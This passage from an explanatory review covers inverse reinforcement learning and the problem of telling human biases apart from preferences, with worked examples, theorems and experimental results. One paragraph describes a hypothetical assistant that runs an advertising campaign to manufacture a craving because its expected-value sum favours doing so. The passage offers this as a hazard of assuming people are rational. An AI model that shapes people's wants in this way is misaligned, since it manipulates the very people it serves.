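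The same ambiguity affects conclusions about people's values. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, which experimental economists have taken as evidence that people care about fairness. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, works out what six kinds of proposer would offer. With $12 to divide, the offers are:

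| Proposer's belief about the chance of acceptance | Wants the most money | Wants both players to do well |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% to 100% as the offer rises from $0 to $6 | $3 | $6 |
| Rises from 0% to 100% as the offer rises from $0 to $6, slowly at first | $6 | $6 |
| Rises from 0% to 100% as the offer rises from $0 to $12 | $6 | $8 |

Four of the six proposers offer half, and two of those four care only about their own money. In the second row, the proposer believes the other player will accept an offer of c with probability c/(12 − c). The proposer keeps 12 − c if the offer is accepted, so the expected payoff is c. Even a selfish proposer therefore does best by offering $6, the point at which the proposer believes acceptance is certain.

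Choices about education raise the same problem. Manski shows that if young people ignore their own ability when they forecast what a degree would earn them, a researcher who assumes they consider it may wrongly conclude that they don't care about earnings.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

All these people choose sensibly given their beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption too. They allow the planner p to be any rule that turns a reward function R into a policy π, written p(R) = π. They assume the observer knows the environment and the person's complete policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise.

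Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. With that planner, the student with the late paper could want anything. Watching the student in more situations wouldn't help, because the observer already knows what the student would do in all of them.

Caution gives an assistant only limited protection. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that for any policy an assistant follows, some reward function makes its regret (the value lost by not acting as well as possible) at least half the largest possible regret. To see why, take the reward function with the widest gap in value, M, between its best and worst policies. Suppose the assistant's policy falls 0.3M short of the best. If we reverse the sign of every reward, the worst policy becomes the best, and the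 assistant falls 0.7M short. The two shortfalls always add up to M, so at least one is M/2 or more.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. A planner and reward function that reproduce a policy contain enough information to generate it, so together they can't be much simpler than the policy. But three absurd explanations are nearly as simple:

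- The person wants nothing. Every reward is 0, and the planner just produces π.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do. The reward is 1 for the action in π and 0 for any other, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do. The reward is −1 for the action in π and 0 for any other, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

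Each account needs a program for the policy and a few extra lines of code. In these accounts, the student had no view about the deadline, set out to miss it, or hated every step towards missing it and took each step because they hated it.

Every sensible explanation also has a reversed one. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that flips the sign of every reward and then plans as p would. Then −p with −R produces the same policy as p with R, because the two reversals cancel. If the student wants to finish on time and is too optimistic, the reversed student wants to miss the deadline but plans, with the same optimism, to achieve the opposite of what they want. Programs for the two planners might differ only in using "min" instead of "max".

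Opposite wants can lead to the same choice even without such a strange planner. In an example from the same paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob with a hand that loses only if he holds the last two tens. She calls his bet. She may want the money and reason from the cards that she is probably ahead, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and reason from his confident play that he has the tens. We could tell which if we could read her thoughts as a program with labelled variables, but nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain. In practice we would watch how she plays when she knows Bob's hand, which assumes that she acts to get what she wants.

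### Testing the argument

The claims have different standing:

| Claim | Status | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Any reward function fits any policy | Theorem | Placing no restrictions on the planner |
| Regret may be at least half the maximum | Theorem of Everitt and colleagues | Being unable to rule out any reward function |
| The three absurd explanations are among the simplest | Theorem | A "reasonable" programming language |
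| The reversed explanation is about as simple as the original | Theorem | A "reasonable" programming language |
| The explanation people would accept is well above the minimum complexity | Conjecture | Informal arguments about human judgement |

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Somebody could design a language in which the right explanation of a person is the single symbol 0 and all others are enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as flipping a sign, add at most c bits to a program. They leave the size of c to intuition.

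A reviewer of an early draft of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper objected that this constant could be large, which would weaken the results. Under a common form of simplicity prior, each extra bit of length halves an explanation's probability, so an explanation 20 bits longer than another starts out about a million times less likely. An explanation described as nearly as simple as another may therefore be much less probable. The same reviewer thought the regret result added little to the earlier theorem and that the main contribution was the argument about simplicity.

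Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Counting running time as well as length does not penalize the first absurd explanation, because it runs as fast as the policy itself. Another proposal requires the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This excludes all three absurd explanations but admits mixtures of them, such as one in which the person wants nothing on some occasions and wants exactly what they do on others.

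The conjecture is the most disputed part. Armstrong and Mindermann extend their point about anchoring to every bias, arguing that specifying the strength of each one takes a lot of information. Whether an explanation is acceptable also depends on whose judgement counts. They cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and an experiment in which some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. They also regard the long failure to find a simple rule for inferring people's wants from their behaviour as evidence for the conjecture, but not proof.

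Critics reply that these arguments show only that the right explanation is complex, when they need to show that it is more complex than the simplest program for the policy. Human behaviour is also complex, and if it really comes from wants and flawed planning, the shortest program for it might contain both. The absurd explanations would then be slightly longer than the true one. Nobody has settled this. But even if the critics are right, simplicity doesn't rule out the reversed explanation, which turns every want into its opposite and needs a program of about the same length, so it is the stronger of the two objections to relying on simplicity.

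### How economists get an answer

Economists have long known a milder version of the problem, in which people maximise but the observer doesn't know their beliefs, rewards or discount factor. Rawat and Rust count 211 unknowns, including 200 transition probabilities, in a model with 10 states and 2 actions. A complete record of behaviour supplies only 10 independent numbers, one choice probability for each state.

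Assuming rational expectations removes those 200, because the researcher can use estimates of the true probabilities instead. Researchers often assume a discount factor as well. For the rewards, they may choose an *anchor action* in each state and assume they know its reward. For example, in a study of serial fiction by Lee and colleagues, readers who give up on a story get a reward of 0. The choice probabilities then determine everything else.

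If the anchor is wrong, the inferred rewards are wrong too, but the model still fits perfectly. Rawat and Rust give an extreme example, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often the person takes it. For someone who smokes on 90% of days, the reward is −0.11 for smoking and −2.30 for not smoking. A Boltzmann model with β = 1 then predicts smoking on exactly 90% of days. This is a noisy version of the second absurd explanation, in which people want whatever they do.

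Some questions can be answered without separating bias from preference. An insurer needs to know only the homeowner's $900 limit to predict whether they will renew at $850. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that some predictions about new policies don't require the separation either. Advising the homeowner is harder because good advice depends on how the $900 divides into a probability and a loss.

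More varied observations can also help within this framework. An observer who knows the discount factor and the transition probabilities can determine a person's rewards up to a constant by seeing the person in two sufficiently different environments. An, Hu and Xiao (2018) drop the assumption of rational expectations and still recover both beliefs and preferences from choice probabilities. They apply their method to women's decisions about paid work. Their result assumes a model of how people choose, so it doesn't contradict the theorem about arbitrary planners.

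### What can break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, assumptions about what people want or what counts as rational that observation alone can't supply. Perhaps the most natural one is that people are nearly rational. Some learning algorithms start from this assumption, which rules out the reversed explanation.

Assuming that people are nearly rational doesn't eliminate the second absurd explanation, because someone who wants to do exactly what they do is perfectly rational. The observer also has to restrict the rewards, for instance by assuming that people care about outcomes such as a flooded house rather than about each act for its own sake. Even then, assuming near-rationality can mislead the observer. An adviser who assumes the homeowner's beliefs are about right will infer a loss of $90,000 and recommend paying $900, which is bad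 advice for someone who stands to lose $30,000.

Assuming that people are rational is riskier still if an assistant can influence them. When an advertising campaign makes people crave a product, an observer who thinks they are still rational will conclude that they really want it. Suppose an assistant gives this conclusion a probability of only 1%. Without the campaign, it can satisfy the person's existing wants, which is worth 10. With the campaign, satisfying the craving is worth 300 if the craving is a real want and 8 if it isn't. The campaign's expected value is 0.01 × 300 + 0.99 × 8 = 10.92, so the assistant runs it.

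Another option is to watch people in tasks with known goals, as researchers did with *Lunar Lander* and tennis. The homeowner could bet on floods in a distant town where they have nothing to lose. If they would then pay at most $3 for the $100 ticket, that suggests they believe the chance of a flood is 3%. This assumes that people judge the risk to the distant town as they judge the risk to their own street, which would be false if wishful thinking made them underestimate the risk at home.

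An observer can also change what people know while keeping the stakes the same. Suppose a forecaster issues a warning before every flood and in 4% of dry years. After a warning, if both homeowners update by Bayes' theorem, the first raises their estimate of the chance of a flood from 1% to 20%, and the second from 3% to 44%. They would now pay about $18,100 and $13,100 for cover, so the adviser can tell them apart.

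This example assumes that money is worth the same whether or not there is a flood. *Bayesian Identification* (Lu, 2019) shows that varying information can separate beliefs from utility without that assumption, if the observer sees how often people choose each option under two levels of information, one strictly more informative than the other. A Bayesian's beliefs after different pieces of news must average out to their initial belief, which helps by excluding some combinations of belief and utility that would fit each choice taken separately. UCLA Economics' *Identifying Beliefs from Choice Data* describes an application to discrimination, where an employer may reject a group's applicants out of dislike or because of beliefs about how well they will work.

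But the method assumes that people update their beliefs correctly. Suppose the second homeowner has mild base-rate neglect, with an α of 0.8 in the formula given earlier. A warning then raises their estimate from 3% to 61%, and they pay about $18,200, almost exactly what the first homeowner would. The adviser would infer a loss of $90,000 and miss both the bias and the false belief.

Or the adviser could ask the homeowner how likely a flood is. Manski recommends collecting stated probabilities because he finds rational expectations implausible. People trying to learn the odds face the same difficulties as economists, who have more data and still disagree about questions such as what education is worth. Since the early 1990s, surveys have asked people how likely they think events such as job loss and crime are.

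*Expectations Data in Structural Microeconomic Models* (Koşar and O'Dea, 2022) explains how to combine survey answers about people's expectations with data on their choices. For example, somebody who saves little for retirement may be impatient or may expect generous Social Security payments. The American Health and Retirement Study asks people how much they expect to receive and how likely they think they are to live to 75. Researchers can put these answers into the model in place of the true values, then find the level of patience that best fits the person's saving.

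This works if people can express their beliefs as numbers and act on the same numbers. With rare events, small errors matter. A homeowner who believes the risk is 3% but answers 2% appears to fear a loss of $45,000 instead of $30,000. Manski suggests letting unsure people give a range, and an answer of 1% to 3% would put the loss between $30,000 and $90,000. Koşar and O'Dea add that unless a model includes how people form expectations, it has to assume those expectations stay the same when circumstances change. An assistant that corrects people's beliefs would therefore need a model that includes how people form them.

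Treating a person's answer as a report of their belief is a normative assumption. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, points out that an algorithm could treat everything people say as more behaviour to predict, much as a listener might treat a dishonest politician's speech. He hopes that a few labelled examples, such as a case of anchoring marked as a bias, would be enough for an algorithm to use psychology papers and novels as evidence about what people want.

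In his pessimistic scenario, the examples don't generalise because preferences and biases overlap too much. Anchoring looks formally much like a taste, and the moral preference for purity seems to reuse part of the emotion of disgust. A more intelligent algorithm would do no better, since the categories themselves would be unclear. (Ratings of AI outputs have a related problem, because comparing raters can't reveal a bias they all share.)

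In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. This assumes that people want the same things in both cases but often have different biases. People discount the future less in what they approve of than in what they do, so the comparison could help to identify present bias. It would miss any error that affects actions and approval equally.

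## Learning the bias from behaviour, and the cost of a wrong model

An observer has to assume something about how people choose, but it could assume very little and learn the rest from behaviour. Shah and colleagues tried this by using a neural network, instead of a formula, to learn how a person plans. To get around the impossibility theorem, they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

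### A neural network as the planner

Shah and colleagues used a *value iteration network*, in which each layer does roughly one round of the Bellman equation. It takes in a map of the environment and a map of the rewards, and gives the probability of each action in every square. Its adjustable weights include the chances that a move succeeds, so training on an overconfident demonstrator can make those chances too high.

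If the researchers know the rewards, they adjust the network's weights until its actions match the demonstrator's. If they have the weights, they guess the rewards, compare the network's resulting actions with the demonstrator's, and adjust the reward of each square to reduce the mismatch.

Their first method learns the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards, freezes it, and infers the rewards in 1,000 other tasks. The second method has no known rewards. It trains the network to imitate simulated optimal planners, uses that network to make a first estimate of the rewards, and then adjusts the network's weights and the rewards together to fit 8,000 biased policies. Starting from optimal planners builds in the assumption that people are nearly rational. In an interview with Filan (2020), Shah agreed that penalising departures from the optimal weights might have been better, because the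 strength of this assumption would be easier to control.

The tasks were set in 14-by-14 grids with walls and seven squares that carried a reward or penalty, and moves sometimes slipped sideways. One simulated demonstrator was optimal and five were biased: a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, an overconfident one and an underconfident one. Each of the six also had a noisy version that chose actions by the Boltzmann rule. To score an inferred reward function, the researchers planned optimally with it and measured what share of the maximum true reward the plan collected. For comparison, they trained the same network on simulated optimal or Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, so that it assumed one of those models regardless of the real demonstrator.

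| Demonstrator | Network assumes optimality | Network assumes Boltzmann | Learned from known rewards | Learned from an optimal start | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 88.5% | 98.1% |
| Overconfident | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% | 86.7% | 97.5% |
| Overconfident, noisy | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 86.3% | 8.7% |
| Naive discounter, noisy | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% | 47.7% |
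| Average of all twelve | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% | 71.9% |

On average, both learning methods beat both fixed assumptions. In the last column, a nearly exact calculation of the Bellman equation replaces the network. Shah and colleagues built this calculation to model the optimal demonstrator.

They conclude that the benefit of learning the planner is "dwarfed" by the loss from using a neural network, but their own figures don't really support this. For the optimal demonstrator, the exact planner earned 98.1% and the network with the same assumption earned 87.3%, a loss of 10.8 points. Learning from known rewards gained 9.8 points on average over assuming Boltzmann rationality and 22.5 over assuming optimality. The exact planner's own average was only 71.9%, because it failed badly on noisy demonstrators. An exact planner that allowed for noise might have beaten everything else in the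 table, but the paper doesn't report one. (The text also gives the second method's score for the optimal demonstrator as 86.2%. In the detailed results that number belongs to a variant that alternates between adjusting the planner and the rewards.)

The averages also don't show how little of the gain came from learning biases. An observer who knew only whether each demonstrator was noisy, and assumed Boltzmann rationality for the noisy ones and optimality for the rest, would have averaged 85.7% by the paper's figures. Learning from known rewards averaged 3.8 points more, nearly all of it from the two noisy discounters. For the overconfident demonstrators, with or without noise, learning from known rewards did worse than the better of the two fixed assumptions.

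The way Shah and colleagues scored the methods explains part of this. Shah told Filan that the score mostly depended on finding the square with the highest reward. A demonstrator who takes a foolish route to the best square still ends up on it, so an observer who assumes the demonstrator is optimal also finds that square.

Shah expected known rewards to help much more than the optimal start, but the difference was small. He thought his network had too few rounds to represent optimal planning exactly, which may account for some of the 10.8 points.

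### Good predictions from wrong rewards

Shah and colleagues also ran their second method without the optimal start. They tested it on new grids, where the rewards were the same but the walls had moved. This version predicted actions better than any other method for all twelve demonstrators, including 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's actions. The rewards it inferred earned 2.6% of the maximum. Shah would expect a random reward function to earn about zero, because the grids had both rewards and penalties.

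The 2.6% figure may be unreliable, because the paper lists it for all twelve demonstrators, which is odd for separate tests. But the variant that alternates between planner and rewards shows the same thing. For the optimal demonstrator, its prediction accuracy was almost the same with the optimal start (62.8% of actions) as without it (63.0%), but the inferred rewards earned 86.2% with it and −4.2% without it.

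The exact planner had the opposite problem. Its rewards earned 98.1%, but it predicted only 25.7% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, when guessing among the five possible actions would get 20%. Several actions are often equally good, so even a planner with exactly the right rewards can fail to predict which one a person will choose.

In *Model Misspecification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Steinhardt and Evans explained how the model that best predicts a person's behaviour can have the wrong reward. Imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks correctly predicts 99 of the 100 days. A model in which the person wants the goal could predict all 100, but if it is slightly wrong about how the person plans and misses two days, it predicts less accurately than the first. The first model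 will fail as soon as a shortcut to the goal appears, because it predicts that the person will carry on with the boring task.

Testing predictions in new situations would expose that error, but not every error. Steinhardt and Evans describe a smoker who would keep smoking even if a cure for addiction existed, perhaps because he is sure he would relapse. A model in which he values smoking would also predict that he keeps smoking, so the test would not expose its error.

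### Learning the reward directly

Shah and colleagues expected better neural planners to make their approach practical. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, got better results by leaving the planner out. They train a network on pairs of behaviour and known rewards to infer rewards directly from behaviour. On the same grid-world test, a version of their method came close to the maximum for all twelve demonstrators and matched or beat Shah and colleagues' first method for each. At least on this test, the earlier loss came from using a neural planner rather than from learning from data.

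They also tried the method on a simulated robot arm. In one test, the demonstrations were only gestures, in which the arm reached towards where an object should go but never picked it up. On a scale where 0 means no progress and 1 means the object reached its goal, a robot trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitate the demonstrator scored 0 or less.

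Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, the method approaches the best possible estimate of the reward. The proof holds only if new demonstrations come from the same kind of people as the training data. Suppose everybody in the training data stops 10 cm to the left of where they mean to stop. The network learns to correct by 10 cm to the right. If a new user stops 10 cm to the right of where they mean to stop, the network's estimate will be off by 20 cm, compared with 10 cm if it had applied no correction.

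The method also needs a lot of labelled data for harder tasks. When the demonstrators circled around a wrong position, the robot scored 0.78 at picking and placing after training on 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each, but only 0.02 after training on 80 tasks with 100 labelled states each. When the labelled states didn't cover everything the robot might try, the inferred rewards sometimes had loopholes the robot could exploit.

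Because there is no planner, nobody can inspect the trained network to see which bias it has corrected. That doesn't matter for a robot that only has to put the object in the right place, but an assistant meant to tell the late student how long a paper usually takes would need to know that the error was in the student's forecast.

### When a biased person reveals more

The robot arm learned much better from systematic errors than from very noisy behaviour. If a demonstrator always reaches for the mirror image of the goal, an observer who knows this can work out the goal exactly. Chan and colleagues also asked whether a biased person could reveal more than a rational one.

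In a simple case from their proofs, a person chooses between an action worth θ and an action worth nothing. A perfectly rational person always takes the first action, whether θ is 1 or 2, so an observer cannot tell which value is correct. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if θ is 1 and 88% of the time if θ is 2. Given enough choices, the observer can tell the two values apart by how often the person chooses the action worth nothing.

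Chan and colleagues tested this in 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions. They gave the observer the correct model of the simulated person and computed the exact posterior after up to 30 steps. They scored it by *log loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the observer assigns to the true reward function, so lower is better. Every type of bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the person's behaviour revealed more about the reward function than a rational person's would. Optimism helped most, at an ω of about 3.2. But the comparison used each bias at its most helpful strength, and many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference harder.

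The result also held in a driving task. The driver wants to move into a lane between two slower cars while keeping up speed, and the observer must infer which of four weights the driver puts on speed. Assigning equal probability to all four weights gives a log loss of 1.386.

| Steps the driver looks ahead | Log loss | Similarity of a single best estimate to the true reward | Share of the best return when planning with that estimate |
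|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 93.9% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 98.1% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 85.6% |

The driver with the longest horizon behaved much the same under all four weights, so the observer learned almost nothing. The short-sighted drivers went off the road to overtake the car in front if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged. The scores are very close to what this description predicts, which is an expected log loss of 0.693 if behaviour separates the four weights into two pairs and 0.824 if it separates one weight from the other three.

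The observer was given the number of steps each driver looked ahead, which it wouldn't have for a real driver. The last two columns come from a different method. Chan and colleagues started its search at the true reward to keep it from getting stuck, so those figures probably make the method look better than it is. Still, in the bottom row, an estimate that barely resembled the true reward led to a plan that earned 86% of the best return.

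Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. This seems unlikely to work on a real road, and it would also assume that people can imitate a bias accurately enough for the robot to decode it.

### What a wrong model costs

The same experiments gave much worse results when the observer didn't know about the bias. Chan and colleagues had it assume that every person was Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. This assumption worsened the results by far more than the difference between any two correctly modelled biases, and sometimes the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior.

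An observer that becomes confident of the wrong answer can end up worse off than if it had learned nothing. With 64 equally likely reward functions, the prior gives the true one a probability of 1/64, a log loss of 4.2. If misleading behaviour lowers that probability to 1/1000, the log loss rises to 6.9. In one of Chan and colleagues' grids, a person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a small reward nearby because the larger one is beyond that range. The observer assumes the person saw both and concludes that the small reward must be worth nearly as much as the large one.

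Steinhardt and Evans show how such a mistake develops over time. In their example, Alice has nine days to do a tedious task and does it on the last. A rational person would do it on the first day or never, since waiting only makes the reward slightly smaller. After six days of waiting, an observer who assumes rationality plus noise is very confident that the task isn't worth the effort to Alice. When she finally does it, the observer attributes her behaviour over all nine days mostly to noise, and the estimate returns to roughly where it began. A second observer, who allows for hyperbolic discounting without assuming it, never becomes confident that the task isn't worth the effort to her.

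The model can also be wrong in ways unrelated to bias. Steinhardt and Evans point out that if an observer wrongly thinks a person could have taken some action, it may infer that the person strongly dislikes that action. An observer that doesn't allow for forgetting might infer that someone who repeatedly resets their password enjoys doing so. Records of behaviour are also often systematically incomplete. A website's logs may show a student reading course notes every evening, but not the exam or job that the reading was for.

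Chan and colleagues found that an observer with an imperfect model of a person's bias can still do better than one that assumes Boltzmann rationality. In many cases, it was enough for the model to have the right type of bias, even at the wrong strength. Even confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a short horizon, did less harm than assuming Boltzmann rationality. A rough model avoids most of the harm, but they add that an observer needs a precise one to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one.

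These results seem to conflict with those of Shah and colleagues, whose exact planner modelled none of the biases but still scored between 96% and 99% with the noiseless discounters and the overconfident and underconfident demonstrators. It scored 87.5% with the short-sighted one. Chan and colleagues attribute the small benefit of learning in the earlier study to its unreliable neural planner. That is probably part of the explanation, but the two studies also measured different things. Scoring well in Shah and colleagues' study mostly requires finding the best square, while log loss depends on distinguishing the true reward function from all the others. An assistant serving somebody at home only needs to know that they like tea best. To decide whether to walk a mile for tea when there is coffee in the kitchen, it also needs to know how much more they like tea. A wrong model of the person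 is more likely to get the strength of that preference wrong than the favourite drink.

### Small errors in the model

Every model of a person will be at least slightly wrong, so it matters how much a small error in the model affects the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* proves that a small error in the model can cause a large error in the reward, but that under certain assumptions the reward error stays small.

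In the pessimistic case, the inferred reward can be badly wrong even if the observer's model is arbitrarily close to the person's real behaviour in every state and for every reward function. Suppose a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ sets whether they favour low or high numbers. This person has a θ near 0, so they favour low numbers, but they also greatly overvalue a tiny interval around 1. The interval is too narrow to change their overall behaviour much. If the observer sees only one choice and it falls in that interval, the observer infers a θ near 1, which is about as wrong as possible.

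Somebody has to place the error exactly where the data will fall for this to happen, which is unlikely by accident. The optimistic theorem rules such cases out by requiring choice probabilities to change smoothly with the reward. It then shows that

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person and the model

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the model's, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant c is larger when choices depend more sharply on the reward. If c is 4 and the divergence is 0.02, the typical error in a reward parameter is at most 0.1. Reducing the divergence to 0.005 lowers that limit to 0.05.

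The smoothness condition (strong log-concavity) means roughly that an action can't become less likely as a reward rises and then more likely again. The paper gives a small grid where this fails because going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

The paper also derives limits for particular biases, and these are very loose. For a false transition model, the divergence is at most

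2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) / (1 − γ)² × (error in the probabilities)

One of the paper's grids has five actions, a goal worth 3 and a γ of 0.98, so the multiplier is 75,000. If a person is wrong about the chance of slipping by one percentage point, the formula allows a divergence of more than a thousand. This limit does shrink in proportion to the bias, but only the experiments offer reassurance. Small divergences went with small errors in the reward in simulated grids and in *Lunar Lander*, with people who misjudged the physics, discounted too steeply or were still learning the game.

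This is compatible with what Chan and colleagues found. A Boltzmann model with β = 10 is very different from a person who can see only four steps ahead, so neither theorem guarantees that the model will do well. The optimistic theorem also assumes that the right model of the person would identify the reward uniquely, so it does not address the problem of telling biases from preferences.

### Fitting β instead of the bias

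If a designer can't model the bias, an easier option is to keep the Boltzmann rule and choose β more carefully. In the interview with Filan, Shah had some sympathy for this. He said an observer needs a choice model that gives every action a reasonable probability and better actions a higher one, and the Boltzmann rule does both. He still expected the rule to lead to the wrong reward when people's mistakes are systematic.

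*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* tested the option by giving people, mostly simulated ones, a known goal and finding the β that best explained their behaviour. The observer then used that β to infer unknown goals. This led to better decisions than a default β of 1 with short-sighted people and with people who judge an experience by its peak. It didn't help with optimists, whose best-fitting β varied so much between goals that the value fitted to one was a poor guide to the next. Even where fitting helped, the observer often did much worse than one who knew the true bias.

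The Boltzmann rule closely fitted the behaviour of people with a discount factor of 0.1, and the best β hardly varied between goals. The observer still couldn't recover what these people wanted, because every reward function explained their behaviour about equally well.

The study also found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose somebody who prefers tea by one unit picks coffee by mistake. An observer who assumes a β of 1 would expect that mistake 27% of the time, given the true preference. With a β of 5, the figure is 0.7%, so the observer nearly rules out the true preference after one mistake. If the person never makes a mistake, the true preference fits best at any β, and a low β only leaves the observer less sure. Shah and colleagues' results show the same asymmetry. The network that assumed optimality earned 8.5% from the noisy but otherwise unbiased demonstrator,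 while the network that assumed noise earned 73.9% from the optimal one.

This may also explain some of the worst results in Chan and colleagues' experiments, where the observer assumed a fairly high β of 10. A fitted β would probably have been lower and done less damage. But a low β protects an observer best when there are few data, and the β study gave its observer only five pieces of feedback for each goal. As with the smoker, enough repetitions of the same bias will overwhelm that protection.

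### How much rests on simulation

Almost all of these results come from simulated people, whose true rewards the researchers know. As Chan and colleagues point out, researchers would have to infer real people's rewards from what those people do or say. If the researchers are wrong about which biases affect their subjects' behaviour or statements, any check against the inferred rewards will be wrong in the same way.

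Two of the studies, both from before 2025, used real people. In the β study, seven people gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned goals. The researchers fitted β on four goals and tested it on the fifth. Slippery controls made the demonstrations difficult to give, and fitting β improved inference from them. It made little difference for comparisons, which people got nearly all right. Fitting helped most when the system could choose which kind of feedback to ask for.

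The other study, on sensitivity to small errors, recorded ten people playing *Lunar Lander* and trained one policy to imitate them all. The players tended to crash because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers then gave the observer a series of models, each mixing near-optimal play with the human policy. The more of the human policy a model contained, the more accurately the observer inferred where the player was trying to land. This result is encouraging, but the series was bound to end at a perfect model of the players. A designer who tries to improve a model by guessing at biases has no such guarantee, and may add a bias that people don't have.

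Recent work has improved the methods more than the evidence about people. Schwarzer and colleagues used only simulated demonstrators, as did Banerjee and colleagues in their work on attention. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses how much each feature varies across demonstrations to judge whether the person was trying to control it. It compares this variation with that of simulated Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, who either care strongly about a feature or ignore it.

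*Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025) had real participants arrange objects according to a rule. The rules an algorithm inferred from their arrangements matched the rule behind the original examples much better than the rules participants wrote down. On the paper's twelve measures of agreement, the inferred rules scored between 0.74 and 1, and the written ones between 0 and 0.86. The study suggests that asking people what they want, the most obvious way to obtain known rewards, can be less reliable than watching them, though it didn't try to learn a bias.

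Assigning people a goal avoids that difficulty if they adopt it. Filan mentions a method from economics that gives them a reason to adopt it by paying them in lottery tickets. Two tickets give exactly twice the chance of winning as one, so if people care only about winning and weigh probabilities correctly, the reward for each outcome is known up to scale. People don't weigh probabilities correctly if they use prospect theory's decision weights, so this design has to assume that they lack one of the biases it might be used to study.

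## Large models trained to predict human choices

Neural networks trained on large records of human decisions now often predict people's choices better than theories that psychologists wrote by hand, without first working out what anyone believes or wants. Predictions of choices are also easier to check than inferences about wants, because researchers can compare them with what people chose and don't need to know what those people want.

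### Gambles with and without a theory

Theories of how people choose between gambles, including prospect theory, grew out of small experiments. Influential papers used a few dozen choice problems, and the largest dataset before 2019 had fewer than 300. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) describes a much larger dataset, choices13k, in which online workers made 242,879 judgements on 13,006 problems, each a choice between two gambles.

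In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues used nearly 10,000 choices between gambles to compare neural networks with different amounts of theory built in. One network had to calculate the expected utility of each gamble and could learn only the curve that turns payoffs into utility. Another could also learn a curve that turns probabilities into decision weights, as in prospect theory. A third network predicted how many people would choose each gamble directly from all the payoffs and probabilities, with no built-in step for calculating utilities or decision weights.

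| What the network could learn | Problems where it predicted the majority's choice |
|---|---|
| A utility curve | 81.41% |
| A utility curve and a decision-weight curve | 82.33% |
| Two curves of each kind, mixed differently for each problem | 84.15% |
| Anything | 84.81% |

The biggest improvement came from dropping the assumption that people value each gamble on its own. How much people value a gamble depends on the alternative, particularly the alternative's payoffs. None of 21 other published theories, including several that allow for context, did better than prospect theory on these data. But when there was only as much data as in earlier experiments, the hand-written theories tended to beat the networks.

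The mixture in the third row recovers most of the free network's advantage and is easier to read. It has two utility curves, one that treats gains and losses alike and one that is loss averse. A separate network sets the weight on each curve based on both gambles. Suppose the loss-averse curve multiplies losses by 2.25 and gets a share m of the weight. Losses then count 1 + 1.25m times as much as gains. The person accepts the earlier even bet to win 110 or lose 100 when m = 0.04, which gives a multiplier of 1.05, but refuses it when m = 0.8, which gives a multiplier of 2.

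If this is right, a person's loss aversion can change from one choice to the next, so an observer who estimated λ from one set of gambles could badly misjudge the same person on another set. The mixture also predicted individual participants a little better than prospect theory (a mean squared error of 0.058 against 0.063), which suggests the effect of context doesn't come only from averaging over different people.

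### Centaur

A network trained on gambles can't predict how people will play a memory game. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built a more general model called Centaur. They transcribed 160 psychology experiments into plain English. Each participant has one transcript, which includes the instructions, everything the participant saw and every response. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, has about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people.

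They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict the responses. They kept the original model's parameters fixed and trained only a small set of added parameters, equal to 0.15% of the model's size. Only the human responses counted towards the training loss, so Centaur learned to predict what people did rather than how experimenters word their instructions. It can base each prediction on everything the participant did earlier in the session.

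The standard score for such predictions is again log loss, computed from the probability the model gave to each actual response and averaged over responses. The table converts these scores back into typical probabilities, so higher is better. The cognitive models are theories written specifically for each kind of experiment.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
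| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
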